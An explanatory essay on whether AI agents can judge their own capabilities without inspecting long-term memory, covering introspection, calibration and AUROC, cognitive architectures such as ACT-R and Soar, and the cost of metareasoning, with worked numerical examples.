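# Whether AI agents can know their own capabilities without inspecting their long-term memory

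## The question, and how self-knowledge is measured

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes judging what one can do. A student does this when choosing which exam question to attempt first. The same ability would be useful to AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that carry out tasks in many steps by reading files, running commands and acting on the results. An agent that could predict which tasks it will complete could decline the others or ask for help. It is not obvious how an agent could make this prediction, because its reasoning cannot examine most of what it has learned.

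*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who needs to fix a bug in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. Before she gives the job to a coding agent, she asks a second agent, built on the same model, how likely the fix is to succeed. The second agent estimates 72%, explaining that the issue is clear, the error message points to the problem, and the fix follows patterns already in the code. The coding agent's patch then fails.

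In the experiments that the example introduces, an agent asked beforehand has the description of the fault and can search the code files and read their history, but it cannot change or run anything. All of this is evidence about the task, as are the three reasons behind the 72%. To estimate its chance of success, the agent also needs evidence about how often a model like itself gets this kind of repair right. The repository doesn't contain this information. If the agent has any, it comes from what training left in the model or from some signal that arises as the model processes the request.

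### Using a memory and inspecting it

An agent's long-term memory is what it retains across tasks. In a language model, this is mainly the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model works. The agent's working memory is what its reasoning can examine at the moment. In a language model, this is roughly the context (the instructions, files and earlier steps) and the current activations, the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes the text.

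A language model's weights serve as its long-term memory, and it uses them to produce every word. Inspecting that memory would mean looking through its contents and finding, for example, that it holds a great deal about one authentication library and almost nothing about another. No step in the model's reasoning does this. The model can generate a question and answer it, but this uses the memory without inspecting it, and retrieves only one item at a time. Some agents also keep notes in files, which they can inspect because reading a file copies it into the context, but these notes are usually a small part of what the agent relies on.

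People are in a similar position with their skills. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that a person can ride a bicycle perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. He distinguished knowing a thing by attending to it from knowing a thing by relying on it while attending to something else. The cyclist relies on a pattern of small muscular acts while attending to the ride. Gilbert Ryle made a related claim in 1949, that someone exercising a skill need not first consider any fact about how to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, this is still the majority view among philosophers.

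Some human memory is less opaque than this. Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, for facts and events, from non-declarative memory, which includes skills. *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* describes only declarative memory as open to conscious access. Even with declarative memory, a person can bring a fact to mind but cannot list everything she knows about Portugal to find out how much she knows.

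An agent that cannot inspect its memory can still know what it is capable of. The cyclist knows that she can ride because she has ridden. In Polanyi's account, people become aware that they got the muscular acts right by succeeding at the performance. Without inspection, the agent needs another source for this knowledge, and the engineer's question is awkward because she asks it before there has been any performance. Polanyi also noted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that the cyclist cannot describe. Similarly, researchers can read a model's weights and activations from outside, with tools that the model's own reasoning lacks.

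A language model cannot inspect its long-term memory because of how it works. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) deliberately build the same restriction into their design for human-like agents, whose reasoning can access only working memory.

### What an agent can report about itself

An agent can report that it has stored a fact, such as the capital of France, or that it will succeed at a task, such as a repair. It can also report what is happening inside it now, for instance that a particular concept is active in its processing. These are different abilities, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reviews them separately as awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, prediction of one's own performance, and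 monitoring of internal states.

Capability means success at a task. Kaddour and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

Here I is whatever the agent has in front of it when someone asks, which might be only the task description or might include a half-finished attempt. What the model has stored affects this probability a good deal but does not determine it. The agent may be able to look up a fact it lacks. It may also fail despite having every relevant fact, because it runs out of steps or cannot run the tests that would expose its mistake. A question about capability therefore needs to specify the agent's tools and limits. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ask models working on software faults whether they will succeed before they use up 70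 tool calls, where a tool call is a single use of an outside program.

Even with all of this fixed, the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two repair tasks from Django, a widely used web framework, that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. The right answer to "can you do this?" was therefore about 90% for the first task and about 10% for the second, and a plain yes or no would have left out those odds.

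### Two senses of introspection

In the strict sense of the word, an agent cannot learn its capabilities by introspection alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits the term to a person's current or very recent mental states. A voter cannot know by introspection alone that she will feel depressed if her candidate loses in November, and most philosophers doubt that people can directly introspect their own character traits. An agent's future success is like the voter's future mood, and a standing ability seems much like a trait. At most, the agent could detect some present state, perhaps the ease with which an approach came up, and infer that it will succeed. That inference could be wrong even if the agent detected the state accurately.

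Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection in a language model. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose an undemanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Even this definition excludes many self-reports. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the whole description to imitation of how human writers describe their work.

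Their other case, in which a model reports its own sampling temperature, passes. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The model cannot read the setting, but the setting affects the text it produces, which then becomes part of its context. If the model looks over its own sentences, finds them sober and predictable, and correctly reports a low temperature, the report does trace back to the temperature itself.

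Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him, shows him the thermometer and asks whether he has a fever. He answers correctly, and his fever caused the reading, but nobody would say he had introspected. Anyone in the room could have read the thermometer, just as anyone reading Gemini's sentences could have guessed at its temperature setting. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, and define introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes as long as it has that advantage. Researchers have devised controlled tests of whether language models have it.

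The weaker sense may be enough for the engineer, because she can act on an accurate estimate however the agent arrived at it. Privileged access matters when she is deciding whether to ask this agent, since a different model, or a simple statistical predictor given the same description, might do as well for less money.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent gives each of a hundred tasks a 72% chance of success and its estimates are accurate, about 28 should fail, so one failed patch does not show that an estimate of 72% was wrong. Researchers therefore compare many estimates with the outcomes and judge them on two separate criteria.

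Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. The simplest measure is overconfidence, the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks one will solve than to the tasks one will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) describes AUROC for agents working through long tasks as the chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure. A value of 1 means that every success received higher confidence than every failure, and guessing would achieve 0.5.

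Suppose that three agents each attempt the same ten tasks, and that each solves the same five.

| Task | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | solved | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | solved | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | failed | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | solved | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | failed | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| 7 | failed | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | solved | 60% | 50% | 90% |
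| 9 | failed | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | failed | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Average | 50% solved | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | | 20 points | 0 | 35 points |
| AUROC | | 0.84 | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent A predicts an average success rate of 70% and succeeds 50% of the time, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Its AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Its five successes and five failures form 25 pairs, and the success had the higher confidence in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. In the other four pairs, the failed task had the higher confidence. Task 4 ranked above tasks 5 and 8, and tasks 6 and 7 both ranked above task 8. Lowering every estimate by 20 points would eliminate Agent A's overconfidence without changing its AUROC, because the tasks would stay in the same order.

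Agent B says 50% every time and succeeds half the time, so on average it is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because all 25 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. The expected calibration error, a stricter test of calibration that Hathidara and others report, would not reveal this either. It sorts the estimates into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compares confidence with success inside each bin, so that overestimates in one bin cannot cancel underestimates in another. Agent B's estimates all fall into a single bin, where they match the success rate exactly.

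Psychologists distinguished the two properties long before researchers asked language models for probabilities. Fleming and Lau (2014) call them bias and sensitivity in *How to measure metacognition*, and warn that people often conflate them when interpreting data.

Barkan and colleagues built a test that shows how much the difference matters in practice. They offered models a series of contracts for coding tasks, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that judged its own abilities perfectly would accept only the half it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

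Suppose the three imaginary agents are each offered ten such contracts and accept whenever their confidence is above 50%. Agent B has no reason to accept or decline, and earns nothing either way. Agent C ranks the tasks perfectly, but its lowest estimate is 80%, so it accepts all ten and also earns nothing. Agent A, whose calibration and discrimination are both flawed, accepts eight, solves five and comes out $2 ahead. An agent needs both calibration and discrimination to know its capabilities well enough to act on its own estimates. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Someone with Agent C's track record could subtract 35 points from each of its estimates and have an excellent guide to which tasks to give it. No such adjustment would help with Agent B, because its estimates don't distinguish one task from another.

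AUROC tends to change with the agent's skill at the task, so a gap in AUROC between a strong model and a weak one may partly reflect the gap in their skill. In the extreme case Fleming and Lau give, someone who guesses every answer in a two-choice task cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because she got the right ones by luck.

Mixed difficulty is a more serious problem for agents. Fleming and Lau assume tasks of roughly constant difficulty, whereas the usual collections of software tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible. In the example of the two Django tasks, a predictor could ignore the attempts themselves and give each one its task's past failure rate, 10% for the first task and 90% for the second. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that this predictor has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.500 within either task. They also cite a predictor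 that uses only fixed properties of the task and reaches 0.841 on software tasks it had not seen before. Either predictor would help the engineer, who only wants to know which jobs to hand over before any attempt exists. But neither has access to the agent's internal state. A high AUROC for an agent's own forecasts may therefore mean only that it can recognise a hard task when it reads one, which another model could perhaps do equally well.

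## A design in which reasoning cannot inspect long-term memory

The design by Laird and colleagues, in which reasoning can access only working memory, comes from research on cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture consists of an agent's memory systems, the form in which it stores information, and the processes that connect them. These stay fixed, while the agent learns its facts and skills or gets them from its designers. Two prominent examples are ACT-R, which psychologists mainly use to model human behaviour, and Soar, which its developers mainly use to build general AI agents. Sigma is a more recent example.

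### The Common Model of Cognition

The Common Model of Cognition sets out what these architectures have in common. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an evolving consensus about what an architecture for human-like cognition must contain. The model is deliberately incomplete because it leaves out anything the community has not agreed on.

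The model has a central working memory, two long-term memories, and modules for perception and movement. The long-term memories are declarative memory, which holds facts, and procedural memory, which holds skills, usually as rules of the form "if working memory contains this, do that". The other modules exchange information with working memory through buffers, reserved areas inside it. A buffer can hold a request to a module, the result, and a status entry such as "busy", "success" or "failure".

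Behaviour comes from a repeating cycle. Procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects one action, which changes working memory for the next cycle. In models of people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Planning is a long run of these cycles, so there is no separate planning module.

Suppose someone asks such an agent for the capital of Portugal. Perception puts the question into working memory. A rule then places a cue, roughly "Portugal, capital, blank", in the declarative buffer. Declarative memory finds the best match and returns "Lisbon" with the status "success", and another rule produces the answer. The agent's reasoning can access the question, the cue, the answer and the status, but not the other stored facts about Portugal, the strength of the fact about Lisbon, or the two rules themselves.

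That strength is an example of metadata, the numbers that an architecture keeps about remembered items. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes a "wall" between these numbers and the agent's reasoning. The architecture updates them automatically and uses them to choose among memories and actions, but no rule can test them. The agent can learn about them only indirectly, for instance by timing a retrieval. The status entries are its only direct source of information about its own processing.

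### What the 2025 proposal adds

In the original Common Model, working memory contains only the agent's goals and the state of its task, so the agent has very little information to use when it reasons about itself. Laird and colleagues propose putting more information about the agent's processing into working memory and letting the ordinary cycle process it. In their design, metareasoning (reasoning about one's own reasoning) uses the same mechanisms as any other reasoning and differs only in its subject.

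The design would give every module a process-state buffer, which expands the old status entry into a fuller report on the module's processing. Besides success or failure, the buffer could contain confidence in a result, a partial result ("the answer starts with an A"), or a sign that an answer exists but the module failed to retrieve it, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing.

Process-state buffers cover only the present moment, so the proposal also includes an episodic memory, which automatically records the contents of working memory over time. The agent can bring a sequence of past situations back into working memory and look for choices to repeat or avoid.

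The agent could also set up hypothetical situations, marked so that it doesn't confuse them with reality. Its ordinary knowledge applies to these situations, so it can find out what it would do in them. By testing a skill this way, the agent can learn about it without inspecting it.

Existing architectures already have some of these features, as Laird and colleagues explain:

| Feature | ACT-R | Sigma | Soar |
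|---|---|---|---|
| Status entries in module buffers | yes | yes | yes |
| Signal that procedural memory could not select an action | no | yes | yes |
| Appraisals of the situation, such as its desirability | no | roughly | no |
| Built-in hypothetical states | no | yes | yes |
| Separate episodic memory | no | no | yes |

Soar comes closest, but its episodic memory is incomplete. When Soar cannot select an action, it creates a substate, a temporary workspace in which it reasons about the difficulty. According to Laird, Soar's episodes are snapshots of the main state and exclude the substates. A Soar agent built this way could recall its situation and what it did, but it would have no automatic record of how it deliberated when stuck.

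Laird and colleagues divide metacognition into initiation, reasoning and termination. Metacognition begins when something about the agent's own cognition appears in working memory, continues while the agent reasons about it, and ends when the agent's reasoning no longer depends on it. In their chess example, metareasoning begins when an agent has run out of memorised opening moves and its procedural memory does not return a definite choice. The agent tries the available moves on internal copies of the position, compares the results, and stops when it settles on a move.

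In another example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers into a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls the episode and notices that it keeps returning to exactly the same situation, with the door closed and more food on the counter. It then learns not to close the door while items remain. The robot discovers the flaw by reviewing its behaviour, without examining the rule that made it close the door, and it does so only after the instructor prompts it.

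Laird and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to long-term memory "sacrifices omniscient metareasoning", but say that in return the design gains efficient processing and forms of memory consistent with neural models. Because the design adds no separate reasoning system, the agent can use all its existing abilities, including learning and acting on the world, for metacognition.

The paper does not define omniscient metareasoning, but the term most naturally means metareasoning with unrestricted access to everything the agent has stored. The paper describes how its examples would work but reports no experiments. It does not measure how much self-knowledge an agent loses without omniscient metareasoning, or what resources fuller access would require, so its case for the trade-off rests on design considerations.

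### The Wordle example

In the most interesting of their examples, an agent uses two signals to draw a conclusion about the contents of its memory, without seeing those contents. The agent is playing Wordle, a puzzle in which players guess a five-letter word, and it assumes that past answers won't come up again.

1. The agent asks its semantic memory (its store of general facts) for a word that fits the letters it has so far. It gets "tripe", and the process-state buffer indicates that the word is uncommon.
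2. It wants to know more, so it searches episodic memory for an occasion when "tripe" was a Wordle answer.
3. The search returns no specific episode, possibly because the agent has played hundreds of games and the memories interfere with one another. But the process-state buffer indicates that the word is very familiar.
4. The agent reasons that an uncommon word would not be so familiar unless it had been an answer before, since it wouldn't have come up in any other situation.
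5. It discards "tripe" and goes back to looking for a word.

Neither signal would have been enough on its own, because many uncommon words have never been answers and many words are familiar from everyday use. Suppose that 100 words fit the pattern. Sixty are common, all of them familiar, and 15 of those are past answers. The other 40 are uncommon, and 10 of those are past answers. The agent finds 9 of these 10 familiar, along with 3 of the other 30 uncommon words. Past answers therefore make up 75% of the words that are both uncommon and familiar, compared with 25% of all uncommon words and about 33% of all familiar words.

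| What the agent knows about the word | Words that match | Past answers among them | Chance of a past answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is uncommon | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| It is familiar | 72 | 24 | 33% |
| It is uncommon and familiar | 12 | 9 | 75% |

The two signals are useful only if the agent knows what usually causes them. The inference here depends on the agent's belief that it rarely sees the word "tripe" outside Wordle. If it had spent the morning reading recipes for offal, it would draw the wrong conclusion from the same signals.

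### Designs with a separate monitor

Laird and colleagues contrast their design with a hierarchical one, which they trace to the psychologists Nelson and Narens. In a hierarchical design, specialised modules sit above ordinary cognition, monitor it, and change how it works. The architectures MIDCA and Clarion are their examples.

MIDCA runs a lower cycle for acting on the world and an upper cycle for managing the lower one. According to Fan and Lan's *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), the upper cycle inspects a trace of the lower one, diagnoses failures and changes the method of reasoning. *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) reports that it can, for example, switch to a different planning algorithm while the agent is running, and describes the explicit separation of the two levels as a primary benefit of MIDCA.

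One of Clarion's four subsystems is metacognitive. It regulates the others and selects goals based on the agent's drives (*Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, 2024). Kralik, Lee and colleagues explain in *Metacognition for a Common Model of Cognition* that it also sets learning rates and thresholds, and determines when to use symbolic rules and when to use neural processing.

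The designs differ in what the monitor can read, which is important for self-knowledge. Laird and colleagues say that in designs with separate upper modules, those modules can access the current state of processing, its history, and representations of the agent's procedural knowledge. An agent with that access could check those representations to see whether it has a method for a certain repair. In the unified design, it would have to try the repair, imagine trying it, or remember having tried it.

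A central monitor raises the problem of the homunculus, a little person in the head who watches what is going on. If it takes intelligence to understand the agent's thinking, the monitor needs a mind of its own, and we then have to explain how that mind works. Kralik and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid this regress by limiting in advance what the top level can do or distributing metacognition over many components. The unified design does something like the second.

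Other researchers still want a separate level. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which sets criteria for agents built on language models, requires a monitor above the agent's main loop and a controller that intervenes when the monitor detects a problem. It also describes Soar's substates as providing this kind of control, so the two approaches may be more similar than they look in diagrams.

Kralik and colleagues describe an intermediate design, an experimental metacognitive module for ACT-R that holds descriptions of the agent's procedures. When a mathematical problem doesn't fit the usual procedure, the agent modifies the description and rehearses the new version. The agent can inspect the description but not the procedure, so the accuracy of its self-knowledge depends on how well the two match.

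No one has shown which arrangement gives an agent more accurate knowledge of itself. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025) reviewed 36 architectures that keep records of their own processing and found no shared standards or benchmarks for evaluating them.

### How ACT-R computes the strength of a memory

The signals in the Wordle example have to come from somewhere. The obvious candidates are metadata, and ACT-R has explicit formulas for them. The strength of a stored item depends mainly on its base-level activation, B, which Dimov (2019), in *A Familiarity-dependent Retrieval Threshold in ACT-R*, gives as:

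B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the time since one of the agent's n encounters with the item, and d is the rate of forgetting, usually 0.5. Every encounter adds to the total, and recent encounters add more. ACT-R then adjusts for context, since items related to what the agent is currently attending to get a boost. Leaving that boost aside, the probability of retrieving the item is:

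P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − τ)/s))

Here τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise.

Suppose a coding agent stored the name of a function and used it 1, 10 and 100 hours ago. With d = 0.5, the three uses contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.416, and its natural logarithm is about 0.35. If the threshold is 0 and the noise is 0.4, the probability of retrieval is 1/(1 + e^(−0.87)), or about 0.70.

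Now suppose the agent has the name wrong. If it used the wrong name 1, 10 and 100 hours ago, B is still 0.35 and the probability of retrieval is still 0.70. Neither formula depends on whether the item is true or on the results of using it. If the agent used the wrong name once more, the probability of retrieving it an hour later would be about 0.87, compared with 0.56 without the extra use.

Dimov interprets activation as the logarithm of the odds that the agent will need the item now, given its context and goal. This is a sensible thing for a memory system to estimate, but an item can be needed and still be false. Activation also depends on the unit of time, so it isn't a literal estimate of the odds. Measuring time in seconds instead of hours would lower every B by about 4.1, and the odds in the example would fall from 1.4 to 0.02, although nothing about the memory had changed. The ranking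 of items would stay the same, and a modeller could restore the retrieval probabilities by lowering the threshold by the same amount. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, criticises the literature for using terms like "log odds" without proving that they apply.

### What an agent can learn from activation

Laird suggested in 2022 that an architecture might display a retrieved item's activation in the buffer as some indication of confidence. The agent would have to know, or learn, how to interpret it. In the example of the function name, high activation would mean that the agent has met the name often or recently and can probably retrieve it again, not that the name is correct.

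Retrieval speed can still be informative to an agent that cannot inspect its long-term memory. Dimov describes the fluency heuristic, in which people judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities is larger, by picking the one that comes to mind faster. Retrieval time in ACT-R falls as activation rises, so an agent that can time its own retrievals could use this heuristic without seeing any metadata. The heuristic works when the agent more often encounters things that score higher on the measure. It does well for city size because people hear more about large cities, but it would do badly for judging whether a claim is true, because people also hear popular misconceptions often.

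Activation can even fall as the agent's ability improves. Laird explains that both ACT-R and Soar learn by compiling steps of reasoning into new rules, which can remove the need to retrieve a fact. A practised agent may therefore stop using a fact it once had to look up, so the fact's activation declines while the agent becomes faster at the task.

On a new task, activation reflects only how strongly the agent remembers the parts. An agent may have used a login library and a database library every day without ever having connected them. Its memories of both will be strong, but their strength doesn't indicate whether it can make the connection. Activation also doesn't account for changed conditions. If the agent in the example waits ten hours, its probability of retrieving the function name drops from 0.70 to 0.23, whether or not the library's developers have renamed the function in the meantime.

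Failed retrievals pose a further problem for the Wordle example. Standard ACT-R has no separate familiarity signal, and every failed retrieval takes the same amount of time, however weak the memory. An agent that timed its own failures therefore could not tell a word on the tip of its tongue from one it had never encountered. People, by contrast, give up sooner when the memory is weaker.

Dimov proposes to add familiarity to ACT-R by combining the activations of all the memories that resemble the cue:

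M = ln(e^(A₁) + e^(A₂) + …)

Each A is the activation of one matching memory. With this addition, something can be very familiar even though the agent can't retrieve any particular memory of it. For example, if ten related memories each have an activation of −1 and the threshold stays at 0, the agent has only about an 8% chance of retrieving any given one. But M is 1.3, well above the 0.35 for the single function name, which the agent would retrieve 70% of the time. This fits the Wordle player's situation, a strong sense of familiarity without a remembered episode. Familiarity is therefore an unreliable guide to ability, because an agent that has read many loosely related pages about a bug may find the bug very familiar and still lack the one fact it needs.

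### Probability and utility

Laird and colleagues also list probability and utility among the metadata. Probability could mean several things here. The 0.70 in the example is the probability that a retrieval succeeds, not a 70% chance of being right. Rosenbloom and colleagues mention another kind, learned expectations about rewards and events. For instance, an agent might learn that repairs following a certain pattern pass their tests 80% of the time.

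This number is much closer to a measure of capability because it comes from outcomes, but it is still a summary of the past. If the tests were weak, the agent has learned only how often it passes weak tests. To apply the number to a new repair, someone or something has to decide which past repairs are similar enough to count. If conditions change, the number stays at 80% until the agent has seen enough new outcomes to change it.

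Utility attaches to rules and indicates how well each has paid off. When several rules fit the situation, ACT-R tends to choose the one with the highest utility, with some noise so that it occasionally tries others. Modellers have used several learning methods, but according to the documentation page *6 simple utility learning*, they all adjust utility to reflect how often a rule leads to reward, discounted by how long the reward takes to arrive. The standard method is:

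new U = old U + α(R − old U)

R is the reward minus the delay in seconds, and α is the learning rate. The Python ACT-R documentation (terry, 2009) gives a starting utility of 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.2.

Suppose a method earns a net reward of 10 on each of its first five uses. Its utility rises from 0 to 2.0, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and 6.7. Then a software update breaks the method, and each failure earns a reward of 0. The utility falls to 5.4, 4.3 and 3.4, so after three failures in a row it is still higher than it was after the first success. Utility is also slow to reflect the value of a new method. Laird notes that ACT-R starts each newly compiled rule at low utility, so a good method may have a low utility simply because it is new.

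A method's utility also differs from its success rate. A method that earns a reward of 10 almost at once but fails half the time would have a utility of about 5, and so would one that earns the same reward every time but takes five seconds. An engineer choosing an agent for an important repair would want to know which kind of method it uses.

Useless steps can also gain utility. In ACT-R, a reward updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward. In an ACT-R version of the refrigerator robot, putting the food away would therefore reward the rule that closes the door after every item. The delay might slightly lower that rule's utility, but the number wouldn't show that the step is unnecessary. In general, a high utility means that a rule has tended to come before success on tasks the agent has already met. It doesn't establish that the beliefs behind the rule are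 true, and the agent has no utility to consult for a task that no existing rule fits.

### What the agent has besides metadata

In the Common Model, metadata mainly influence what the modules retrieve and learn. Some of this information may also reach the agent's reasoning through process-state buffers. An agent that had only these metadata would know rather little about its own capabilities, but Laird and colleagues expect the agent to learn about itself from many other sources.

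An agent with this design can observe the results of its actions and keep them in episodic memory. Other agents can point out its mistakes, as the instructor does with the robot. It can also read about psychology and apply what it reads to itself. It can store a conclusion such as "I struggle with math" as an ordinary fact and retrieve it later. If asked about the engineer's bug, it might recall earlier repairs and what reviewers thought of them. Laird and colleagues therefore do not defend the stricter claim that an agent can know itself from metadata alone, and the weaknesses of the ACT-R numbers are not in themselves an objection to their proposal.

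These other sources also have limits. An agent's stored conclusion about itself has an activation like any other fact, so a mistaken one can be easy to retrieve. Episodes are slow to consult because, as Laird explains, Soar can make only one retrieval at a time, which returns the most recent episode that fully matches the cue. To find its success rate on similar repairs, an agent would have to go through the episodes one by one and keep count. If it stopped at the first, its estimate would be based only on its latest attempt.

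Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledge that the extension to metacognition is also not yet part of the consensus. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Bello and Bringsjord raised a directly relevant objection to the Common Model, that it had no account of how an agent represents itself. In their example, a man's colleagues are discussing their preferred candidate for director. He does nothing because he doesn't realise that they mean him. Once he learns that he is the candidate, he may try hard to talk them out of it.

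An agent's record of its own work could fail in the same way. A log entry recording a failed patch is evidence about the agent's ability only if the agent recognises the patch as its own. Episodic memory helps because it stores only the agent's own experiences, but much of the evidence that Laird and colleagues have in mind comes from outside sources, such as test results, comments and books. To use this evidence, the agent needs to know which parts apply to itself. Under their proposal, the agent would learn how to tell or its designers would supply that knowledge, but the proposal does not specify the knowledge in detail.

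## Theory and simulation: what fuller inspection would cost

Laird and colleagues defend giving up omniscient metareasoning in return for efficiency. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time and computation an agent would need to look through its memory, and how much it would learn. Metareasoning researchers have studied the first question since the 1980s by treating each step of thinking as an action that uses time and computation and may not be worth taking. Searching memory is one such step, and so is imagining an attempt at a repair.

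### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation in 1991. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, illustrate the idea with a chief executive who is about to carry out an unpopular policy, such as closing factories, and could first run a simulation of its effects. Closing the factories is her default action, the one she would take if she stopped thinking now. The net value of the simulation is:

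net value = (utility of the action chosen afterwards − utility of the default action) − cost of the time taken

If the simulation leaves her decision unchanged, it has no benefit, however much she learns from it. Since she can't know this in advance, she has to work with expected values. Suppose closing the factories is worth 10 to her, and there is a 30% chance that the simulation will reveal an alternative worth 30. The expected benefit is 0.3 × (30 − 10), or 6. If the delay loses her 4, the simulation has a net value of 2 and she should run it. If the delay loses her 7, she should close the factories without running it.

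An ideal agent would keep performing whichever computation has the highest expected net value until none has a positive expected net value, and then act. But a computation is often valuable only because of what the agent computes next, so to value it exactly, the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow. Russell and Wefald's shortcut was to value each computation as if it were the last, which makes an agent stop computing too early when it would need two or three results to change its decision.

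### How much thinking a decision is worth

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes the problem of choosing computations as a metalevel decision process. Its states are the results of the agent's computations so far. In each state, the agent can run another computation, at a penalty of c, or stop and take the option that looks best given the results. The optimal policy maximises the expected utility of the final choice minus the total penalty.

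Hay and colleagues proved that, under the optimal policy, the expected number of computations N has a limit:

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it knew the utility of every option before choosing. Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts, for example, pay $1 for a success and charge $1 for a failure. With a 50% chance of success, an agent expects to earn nothing if it chooses without further thought. If it accepts only the contracts it can fulfil, it earns an average of 50 cents per contract offered, so perfect information is worth 50 cents. If each computation costs 2 cents, the optimal policy performs at most 25 on average.

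| Agent's estimate of its chance | Expected earnings without further thought | Expected earnings with perfect information | Value of perfect information | Limit on average computations at 2 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 25 |
| 72% | $0.44 | $0.72 | $0.28 | 14 |
| 95% | $0.90 | $0.95 | $0.05 | 2.5 |

The same number is the most that inspecting memory could be worth for this decision. Even a complete inspection that revealed exactly which contracts the agent could fulfil would waste money if it cost more than 50 cents per contract. Full access makes more sense for an agent that will face many similar contracts, because it can spread the cost of one inspection over all of them.

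The agent has to calculate the value of information from its own estimates, so overconfidence can make it undervalue that information. An agent that puts its chances at 95% when they are really 50% will value perfect information at 5 cents instead of 50. It will therefore stop after an average of at most two or three computations, although further checks might have corrected its estimate.

The limit applies to the average, and a single run can last much longer. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. If simulations are cheap, the agent benefits from running another whenever the uncertain option's simulated successes and failures are nearly equal, and they can stay nearly equal for any length of time. Some problems have a firm maximum. Suppose the agent with the contract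 initially thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and each computation is a simulated attempt costing 2 cents. Hay and colleagues' formula then gives a maximum of 22 simulations.

### Why optimal metareasoning is impractical

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) studies agents whose environment keeps changing while they plan. In one example, a Mars rover has to decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Running its planner longer would give it a better plan, but the storm may damage it in the meantime. At every step, the rover can either follow its current plan or let the planner run a little longer.

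In Lin and colleagues' formulation, the rover's choice depends on the state of the world and the planner's complete configuration, including everything the planner has recorded so far. This comes close to omniscient metareasoning, at least about the agent's current thinking. They proved that finding the optimal policy is at most polynomially harder than running the planner on the original problem, meaning that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the planner's running time.

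This rules out an exponential increase, but the increase can still be enormous. If the world has 1,000 possible states and the planner passes through a million configurations, the metareasoning problem has a billion combined states. Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", and size is only one of their reasons. Their proof sets up the metareasoning problem by running the planner until it finishes and recording every configuration. By then the rover has already solved the problem it was deciding whether to think about. This full run may be avoidable, but they could not show that it is without further assumptions about the planner. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner moves from each configuration to the next. An agent without this knowledge would have to learn it, which is harder still.

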